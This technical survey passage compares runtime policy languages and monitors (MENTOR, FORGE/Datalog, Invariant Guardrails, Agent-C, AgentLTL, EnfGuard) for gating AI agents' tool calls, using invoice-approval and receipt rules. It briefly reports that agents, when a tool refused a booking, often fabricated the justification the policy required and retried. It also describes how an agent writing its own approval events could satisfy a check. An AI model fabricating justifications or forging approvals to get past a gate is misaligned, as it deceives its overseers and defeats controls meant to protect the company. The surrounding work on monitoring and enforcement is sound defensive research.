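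MENTOR can also constrain a call's arguments using the entity's history. A constraint can test whether an event occurred, count events, fetch the latest one, or list the values from all of them. To handle revocations, a rule author can list the people who approved an invoice and those who revoked, but the core grammar has no operation for finding someone on the first list who is missing from the second. If an invoice never receives more than three approvals, the rule author can test the three names one by one. The paper leaves some list functions out of its grammar, so the software may offer a more direct way to compare the lists.

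The method with a fixed list of people works for dual control but not for the batch rule. An approval names an invoice but no batch, so the approval is not part of the batch's history.

The experiments with MENTOR show that an agent may invent the witness for an existential rule. Without a guard, when the tool rejected a business-class booking, agents often made up the urgent reason that the travel policy requires and tried again. MENTOR accepts a reason only if the user's request contained it. A payment rule needs the same protection, because an agent that can write approve events itself can always satisfy "somebody approved this invoice".

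MENTOR follows each refusal with advice, such as naming the missing earlier call or giving a corrected argument. In an airline domain adapted from tau2-bench, Anand and colleagues found that an agent's probability of succeeding in all five runs of a task rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Deriving permission from recorded facts

A Datalog policy derives new facts from recorded ones. In the general form that *Large-scale Ontological Reasoning via Datalog* (2020) defines, a rule has a head, which is the conclusion, and a body of conditions, some of which may carry a "not". FORGE, the policy engine of Palumbo and colleagues, turns the recorded messages, calls and results into facts whenever an agent proposes an action. It releases the action if the policy derives Allow for it and does not derive Deny. The payment rule takes one line:

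```
Allow(p) :- Pay(p, i), Approve(u, i).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The variable u occurs only in the body, which is the "if" part of the rule, so its implicit "for every" amounts to "there exists". The facts cover only what has happened so far, so the rule needs no operator for "earlier".

Using a variable twice in the body creates a shared witness, and adding a second approver gives dual control:

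```
Allow(p) :- Pay(p, i), Approve(u, i), Appointed(u).
Allow(p) :- Pay(p, i), Approve(u, i), Approve(v, i), u != v.
```

These lines belong to two different policies. If they were in the same policy, either would be enough to allow the payment. To handle revocations, the facts also have to record the order of events, so that the policy can check whether a revocation followed the approval.

A "for every" inside the body needs a detour through "not". As in the MonPoly version, the batch rule first finds the people who missed an invoice:

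```
Approver(u)  :- Approve(u, i).
Gap(b, u)    :- Include(b, i), Approver(u), not Approve(u, i).
Allow(b)     :- PayBatch(b), Approver(u), not Gap(b, u).
```

In the trace where Ann approved i1 and i2 and Bob approved i3, Ann and Bob each have a gap, so the policy derives no permission and FORGE blocks the payment. The engine must finish computing Gap before using "not Gap", which FORGE's version of Datalog permits as long as no fact depends on its own negation.

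Datalog therefore covers all five classes. Xiao and colleagues point out that it has no temporal operators, so a policy can require that something happened earlier but can't require a later action, such as a confirmation after each refund. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the system, then called PCAS, raised policy compliance across several leading models from 48% to 93%.

Sometimes it is uncertain whether a witness is genuine, for example when software has to recognise an approval in an email. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that assigns probabilities to the recorded facts and turns each logical step of a Datalog policy into a polynomial. If x and y stand for two possible approvals, "at least one of them" becomes x + y − xy. If the approvals are independent and have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 of being genuine, the probability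 that at least one is genuine is 0.98.

### Matching events that did not happen

Rules in Invariant Guardrails, a rule language from Invariant Labs, instead describe bad behaviour, and anything that matches no rule is allowed. The company's *Reference for Rule Writing* shows that each rule consists of "raise", an error message, "if" and a pattern. An arrow in the pattern connects an event to a later one.

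Patterns that describe violations suit bans, such as a rule against sending email outside the company after a tool has returned personal data. The variables in a pattern are existential, but a match is a violation, so the rule requires that no matching events exist.

A pattern that matches only events that occurred can't describe an unapproved payment, because the approval is missing. A rule that matched an approval followed by a payment would flag the approved payments instead of the unapproved ones. The language has a "count" quantifier, which the company's example uses to detect an agent that checks a status and then repeats the check two to ten times. Setting the upper limit to zero might express a missing event, but the example counts only later calls, and a payment rule would need to count approvals before the payment.

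The dependable solution is a lookup whose result the rule can match:

```
raise "Unapproved payment" if:
    (call: ToolCall)
    call is tool:pay({ approved: "no" })
```

FORGE avoids this difficulty because it blocks whatever the policy does not allow. If nobody approved the invoice, no rule derives Allow, so FORGE blocks the payment without explicitly testing for a missing event.

### Coverage of the five classes

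In the table, "lookup" means that trusted code outside the rule has to find the witness.

| Language | Universal only | Single-event witness | Shared witness | Two distinct witnesses | Covering witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | yes | yes | lookup | fixed list of people | lookup |
| AgentLTL | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ContrAgent | if one stored value is enough | if one stored value is enough | lookup | lookup | lookup |
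| MENTOR | yes | yes | limited number of approvals | fixed list of people | lookup |
| Datalog (FORGE) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, with "not" |
| Invariant Guardrails | yes | lookup | lookup | lookup | lookup |

AgentLTL's entries assume that the author writes the predicates that compare positions.

Agent experiments have repeatedly tested universal rules and single-event witnesses. Shared witnesses occur in the airline policies of tau-bench and tau2-bench, but none of the papers reports separate results for those rules, and none describes an experiment with dual control or a covering witness. The benchmarks mostly give the agent one customer or one task, so no run has several people whose approvals a monitor would need to tell apart.

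## Deciding when a missing approval is a final violation

Besides a language that can express the rule, a gate needs a way to determine whether a missing witness may still arrive. When the agent proposes a call and the trace contains no witness for it, the gate should block the call if none can arrive later. Blocking the call while a witness may still arrive can stop legitimate work.

### Approvals come before, receipts come after

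The central payment rule looks back from each payment to an earlier approval. A company may also have a rule that looks ahead. If receipt(p) means that the agent files the receipt for payment p, the company could require

□ ∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ◇ receipt(p) )

Right after a payment, the required approval and receipt may both be missing, but only the receipt can still arrive. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) distinguish four states of a rule in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. The trace either satisfies or violates the rule, and that status is permanent if no continuation of the trace can change it, or current if one can.

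| Event | Approval rule | Receipt rule |
|---|---|---|
| approve(ann, i1) | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| pay(p1, i1) | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| receipt(p1) | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| pay(p3, i3) | permanently violated | currently violated |
| approve(bob, i3) | permanently violated | currently violated |

Bob's approval comes too late, because no later event can put an approval before the payment. The approval rule is a safety rule, so no continuation can repair a trace that breaks it. As Winkler and colleagues note, a safety rule is never "currently violated", meaning violated but still repairable, so a monitor doesn't need to check whether a repair is possible.

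A first-order monitor such as MonPoly can therefore decide whether a payment violates the approval rule as soon as the payment occurs. The same is true of the rules for revocations, dual control and batches, since they also depend only on events before the payment.

The gate can later allow a payment that it blocked as a final violation. It tests the payment on a trial extension of the trace, and a blocked payment never enters the real trace. If Bob approves i3 an hour later, the agent can propose pay(p3, i3) again, and the gate will allow it.

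### Strong and weak verdicts for quantified event automata

For quantified event automata, Barringer and colleagues call a verdict strong if no continuation can change it and weak otherwise. To compute strong verdicts, they first identify special states of the automaton. A strong failure state is a non-accepting state from which no path leads to an accepting one. A strong success state is an accepting state from which every path leads only to accepting ones. Their check then uses the quantifiers:

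- It reports strong failure if all quantifiers are universal and some copy of the automaton has only strong failure states left.
- It reports strong success if all quantifiers are existential and some copy has reached a strong success state.
- In every other case, it reports weak success if the QEA accepts the trace so far and weak failure if it does not.

The ban on approving one's own request has only universal quantifiers, so one permanently violated copy is enough for a strong failure. If Ann requests i1 and then approves it, her copy for i1 is permanently violated.

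When a rule mixes "for every" and "there exists", a single copy proves little about the rule as a whole. Bob's copy may have failed permanently while Ann's accepts, and one approved payment doesn't guarantee that the next will have an approver. The published check therefore reports only weak verdicts for mixed rules.

This is cautious, but it loses information that matters for a gate, because a violation that can't be repaired gets the same verdict as unfinished work. Suppose the trace contains only pay(p3, i3). Under ∀p ∀i ∃u, anyone who approves i3 later gets a copy that has already failed, so no continuation can save the trace. The check still returns weak failure, as it does for the receipt rule after pay(p1, i1), where the agent only has to file a receipt.

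### A sharper test for mixed quantifiers

The definitions allow a sharper test, which Barringer and colleagues do not give. Call a copy lost if all its paths have reached strong failure states. The monitor then takes three steps:

1. It adds a stand-in to the domain of u, representing everybody who has not yet appeared in the trace.
2. It gives the stand-in's copies the states of the partial bindings that leave u open.
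3. It evaluates the quantifiers as usual, but with "is not lost" in place of "accepts". If the result is false, the violation is final.

After pay(p3, i3), the stand-in's copy is lost because its slice starts with a payment. If Ann has approved only other invoices, her copy for p3 and i3 is lost too. No candidate remains, so the violation is final.

The test also works for the stronger batch rule. In the earlier trace, Ann approves i1 and i2, Bob approves i3, and the agent pays batch b1. Before the payment, no copy is lost, since Ann or Bob could still approve the rest. After paybatch(b1), Ann's copy for i3 is lost, as are Bob's copies for i1 and i2 and the stand-in's copies for all three, so the violation is final. Dual control needs two stand-ins, because two people who have not yet appeared could both approve.

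A "final" verdict from this test is always correct, but the test can miss a final violation that depends on numbers. Suppose the instalments on a €500 invoice must eventually add up to exactly €500. Once the agent has paid €600, no further payment can bring the total back to €500, yet the automaton may still have a transition from "unsettled" to "settled". Winkler and colleagues give a similar example, in which a number must keep rising and eventually equal 2, but has already reached 3. They also point out that no method can always find the exact state once rules contain arithmetic.

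### Where Agent-C and AgentLTL draw the line

In Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues call a trace compliant unless every continuation violates the rules. Agent-C checks this directly by appending the proposed call to the trace and using Z3, an automated logic solver, to determine whether the trace and the rules can both be true. The events up to the proposed call are fixed, but Z3 can fill later positions with any events.

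For pay(p3, i3), the rule requires an approval at an earlier position. The solver can't change earlier positions, so it finds no solution and Agent-C blocks the call. For pay(p1, i1) under the receipt rule, the solver can place receipt(p1) at the next position, so Agent-C allows the call.

When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C appends a special end event, after which no tool call is allowed. If the receipt is still missing, the solver can't find a valid position for it, and the run ends with an error; Agent-C doesn't file the receipt itself. Kamath and colleagues prove a guarantee for complete runs, but it covers only those that end without this error.

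Before it checks any calls, AgentLTL sorts the rules by whether they are enforceable. Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if at least one finite trace breaks it regardless of how the trace continues. The approval rule is enforceable because an unapproved payment produces such a trace. A receipt could always come later, so the receipt rule is not enforceable, and AgentLTL leaves it for evaluation after the run.

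An enforceable rule can be false at one point in a trace and become true later. AgentLTL's built-in predicate Before(approve, pay) is false until the trace contains both calls. It is enforceable because a payment before the first approval violates it permanently. But it is also false after approve(ann, i1) alone, even though nothing has gone wrong. A gate that blocked whenever the formula was false would stop the agent from putting i1 in a batch before paying it. Elkoussy and Perez therefore block only definitive violations, although their published algorithm does not specify the function that tests for them.

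AgentLTL also checks its enforceable rules one at a time, while Agent-C gives the solver all the rules together. Suppose the company forbids filing receipts after the agent closes the month's books. If the agent has paid p1 and tries to close the books before filing p1's receipt, the rule requiring the receipt and the rule forbidding late receipts can each still be satisfied on their own, but not together.

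| Situation | Agent-C | AgentLTL |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes an unapproved payment | blocks it | blocks it |
| The agent proposes an approved payment with no receipt yet | allows it | allows it |
| The agent finishes without the receipt | ends the run with an error | reports a violation afterwards |
| The agent closes the books without the receipt | blocks the closing | allows the closing |

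If AgentLTL allows the closing, the agent can no longer file the receipt without breaking the other rule.

Agent-C and AgentLTL also treat inconclusive answers differently. AgentLTL blocks a call only if it finds a definitive violation, so an inconclusive answer lets the call through. Agent-C releases a call only if the solver finds that the rules can still hold, so an inconclusive answer blocks the call, which is the safer default for payments.

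Checking whether a trace can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule can be slow. Winkler and colleagues compared two methods on 3,637 pairs of a business-process rule and a trace, allowing three minutes per pair. One method builds an automaton for the rule in advance. The other, called progression, rewrites the rule after each event into whatever remains to be satisfied, then uses a solver to check whether that is still possible. The automaton method finished 2,621 pairs, with a median time of 0.01 seconds, and progression finished 3,535, with a median of 0.19 seconds.

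In every case where progression alone timed out, the rule ended up permanently satisfied or permanently violated. Winkler and colleagues think this is because the solver then has to prove that no suitable continuation exists, which is harder than finding one. A gate that relies on a solver may therefore wait longest for final verdicts. For rules about the past, it can avoid the wait by checking only whether the rule holds now.

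### What a gate should do with each verdict

| Verdict on the extended trace | Action |
|---|---|
| Strong success | Allow the call and stop monitoring the rule |
| Weak success | Allow the call and keep monitoring |
| Weak failure | Block if the rule must hold after every event; otherwise allow, and check again at a set point |
| Strong failure | Block the call |

Blocking on weak failure is right for the central payment rule and for dual control, because a single payment without the required approvals is already a breach. For these rules, the published check reports the failure as "weak" only because the check is conservative.

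It is wrong for rules that the agent has to break temporarily while it works. Suppose the company also wants no batch to be left without a person who has approved all its invoices. The automaton for the batch rule can express this if its "waiting" state, for an invoice in the batch that the person has not yet approved, is no longer accepting:

| Event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| include(b1, i1) | weak failure |
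| include(b1, i2) | weak failure |
| approve(ann, i1) | weak failure |
| approve(ann, i2) | weak success |
| include(b1, i3) | weak failure |
| approve(ann, i3) | weak success |
| paybatch(b1) | weak success |

A gate that blocked every weak failure would refuse the first invoice, and Ann would never have a batch to review. The gate should use the verdict only when the agent proposes paybatch(b1) or tries to finish. If the agent tried to pay before Ann approved i3, the gate would still block the payment. The sharper test gives the same results at each call without a list of checkpoints, but the gate must still check for unfinished batches at the end. Even the original batch automaton rejects every trace with a batch until the first approver appears, so it needs care here too.

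The gate also has to handle violations that are already in the log. Suppose an employee pays p3 by hand, without approval and without going through the gate. The approval rule is then permanently violated, and a gate that checks the verdict for the whole trace would block every later call, however harmless. By their definitions, Agent-C and AgentLTL have the same problem. MonPoly reports violations position by position, so a gate that uses it can block only the payments that lack an approval. With the other systems, the company could report the old violation to a person and leave that payment out of the trace the gate checks.

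After a refusal, the agent must be able to try again once the approval arrives. AgentLTL's "soft-block" setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule, so it would stop an agent that kept retrying while it waited for Bob. In Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, three of seven models had lower compliance scores with this setting than without enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.596 without enforcement, 0.530 with soft-block, and 0.867 when the gate blocked with a warning but never ended the run.

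Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet filed the receipt, ending the run prevents the one call that would restore consistency.

### Tools that cause the missing event

A gate that only blocks calls can't produce a receipt, but it can keep the agent from missing a deadline counted in calls. If the receipt must come within five calls of the payment and the agent has already made four others, the gate can refuse everything except the receipt. A deadline in minutes passes even if the agent does nothing, so meeting it may require a tool that can act by itself.

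Hublet, Basin, Krstić, Traytel and colleagues have developed enforcement tools for first-order temporal logic. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* presents EnfPoly, which only reacts to events and does not support rules about the future. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, introduces WhyEnf, which can also act when no event arrives. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) presents WhyEnf's successor, EnfGuard, which adds support for counts, sums and user-written Python functions.

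These tools distinguish events they can suppress, events they can cause, and events they can only observe. Hublet et al. (2024) explain in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* that which category an event belongs to depends on the system and its interface with the tool. A rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must happen too" is enforceable only if the tool can suppress A or cause B.

For the approval rule, the tool should be able to suppress payments but only observe approvals. If the company let it cause approvals, the tool could satisfy the rule by issuing an approval that nobody gave. Receipts are different, because an ordinary program can file them correctly. With a deadline of 30 minutes, the receipt rule becomes

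□ ∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ◇[0,30] receipt(p) )

Hublet, Lima and colleagues work through a rule of the same form. Applied to payments, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. At minute 0, the agent makes payment p1. The tool allows it and stores the obligation "receipt(p1) within 30 minutes".
2. At each minute, the tool reduces the remaining time by one.
3. If the agent files the receipt in time, the tool drops the obligation.
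4. If the receipt is still missing at minute 30, the tool causes receipt(p1).

The deadline is necessary because without one, there is no last moment at which the tool must act. The algorithm for making an "eventually" condition true also requires a finite limit.

An enforcer is sound if the resulting trace always follows the rule, and transparent if it leaves a trace that already follows the rule unchanged. Hublet and colleagues prove EnfGuard's algorithm sound for all the rules it accepts and transparent for some of them. They also measured its delays on an ordinary desktop processor, replaying each log at the highest tested speed at which the tool could keep up:

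| Rules | Average delay per rule | Longest delay per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 privacy rules for job applications | 0.28–0.87 ms | 2–3 ms |
| 11 data-use rules from a Nokia project | 0.53–5.9 ms | 5–29 ms |
| 7 of 8 rules for a distributed computing platform | 0.23–2.7 ms | 3–281 ms |
| 6 fraud-detection rules with counts or sums | 5.1–54 ms | 9.4–392 ms |

EnfGuard could not enforce the eighth platform rule in real time. On the largest privacy rule, EnfGuard's longest delay was 3 ms and WhyEnf's was 110 ms. Most of the delays are short enough for a gate on an AI agent's calls, although these logs don't come from agents. Spending limits may be slower to enforce, since rules with counts or sums had some of the longest delays.

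The tool's commands also have to take effect in the real system. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues make developers responsible for ensuring that actions report the right events and that the system can make the necessary changes. For the receipt rule, the company has to connect the command "cause receipt(p1)" to a program that files the receipt. If the program only writes receipt(p1) to the log, the monitor will report that the rule holds even though no receipt exists.
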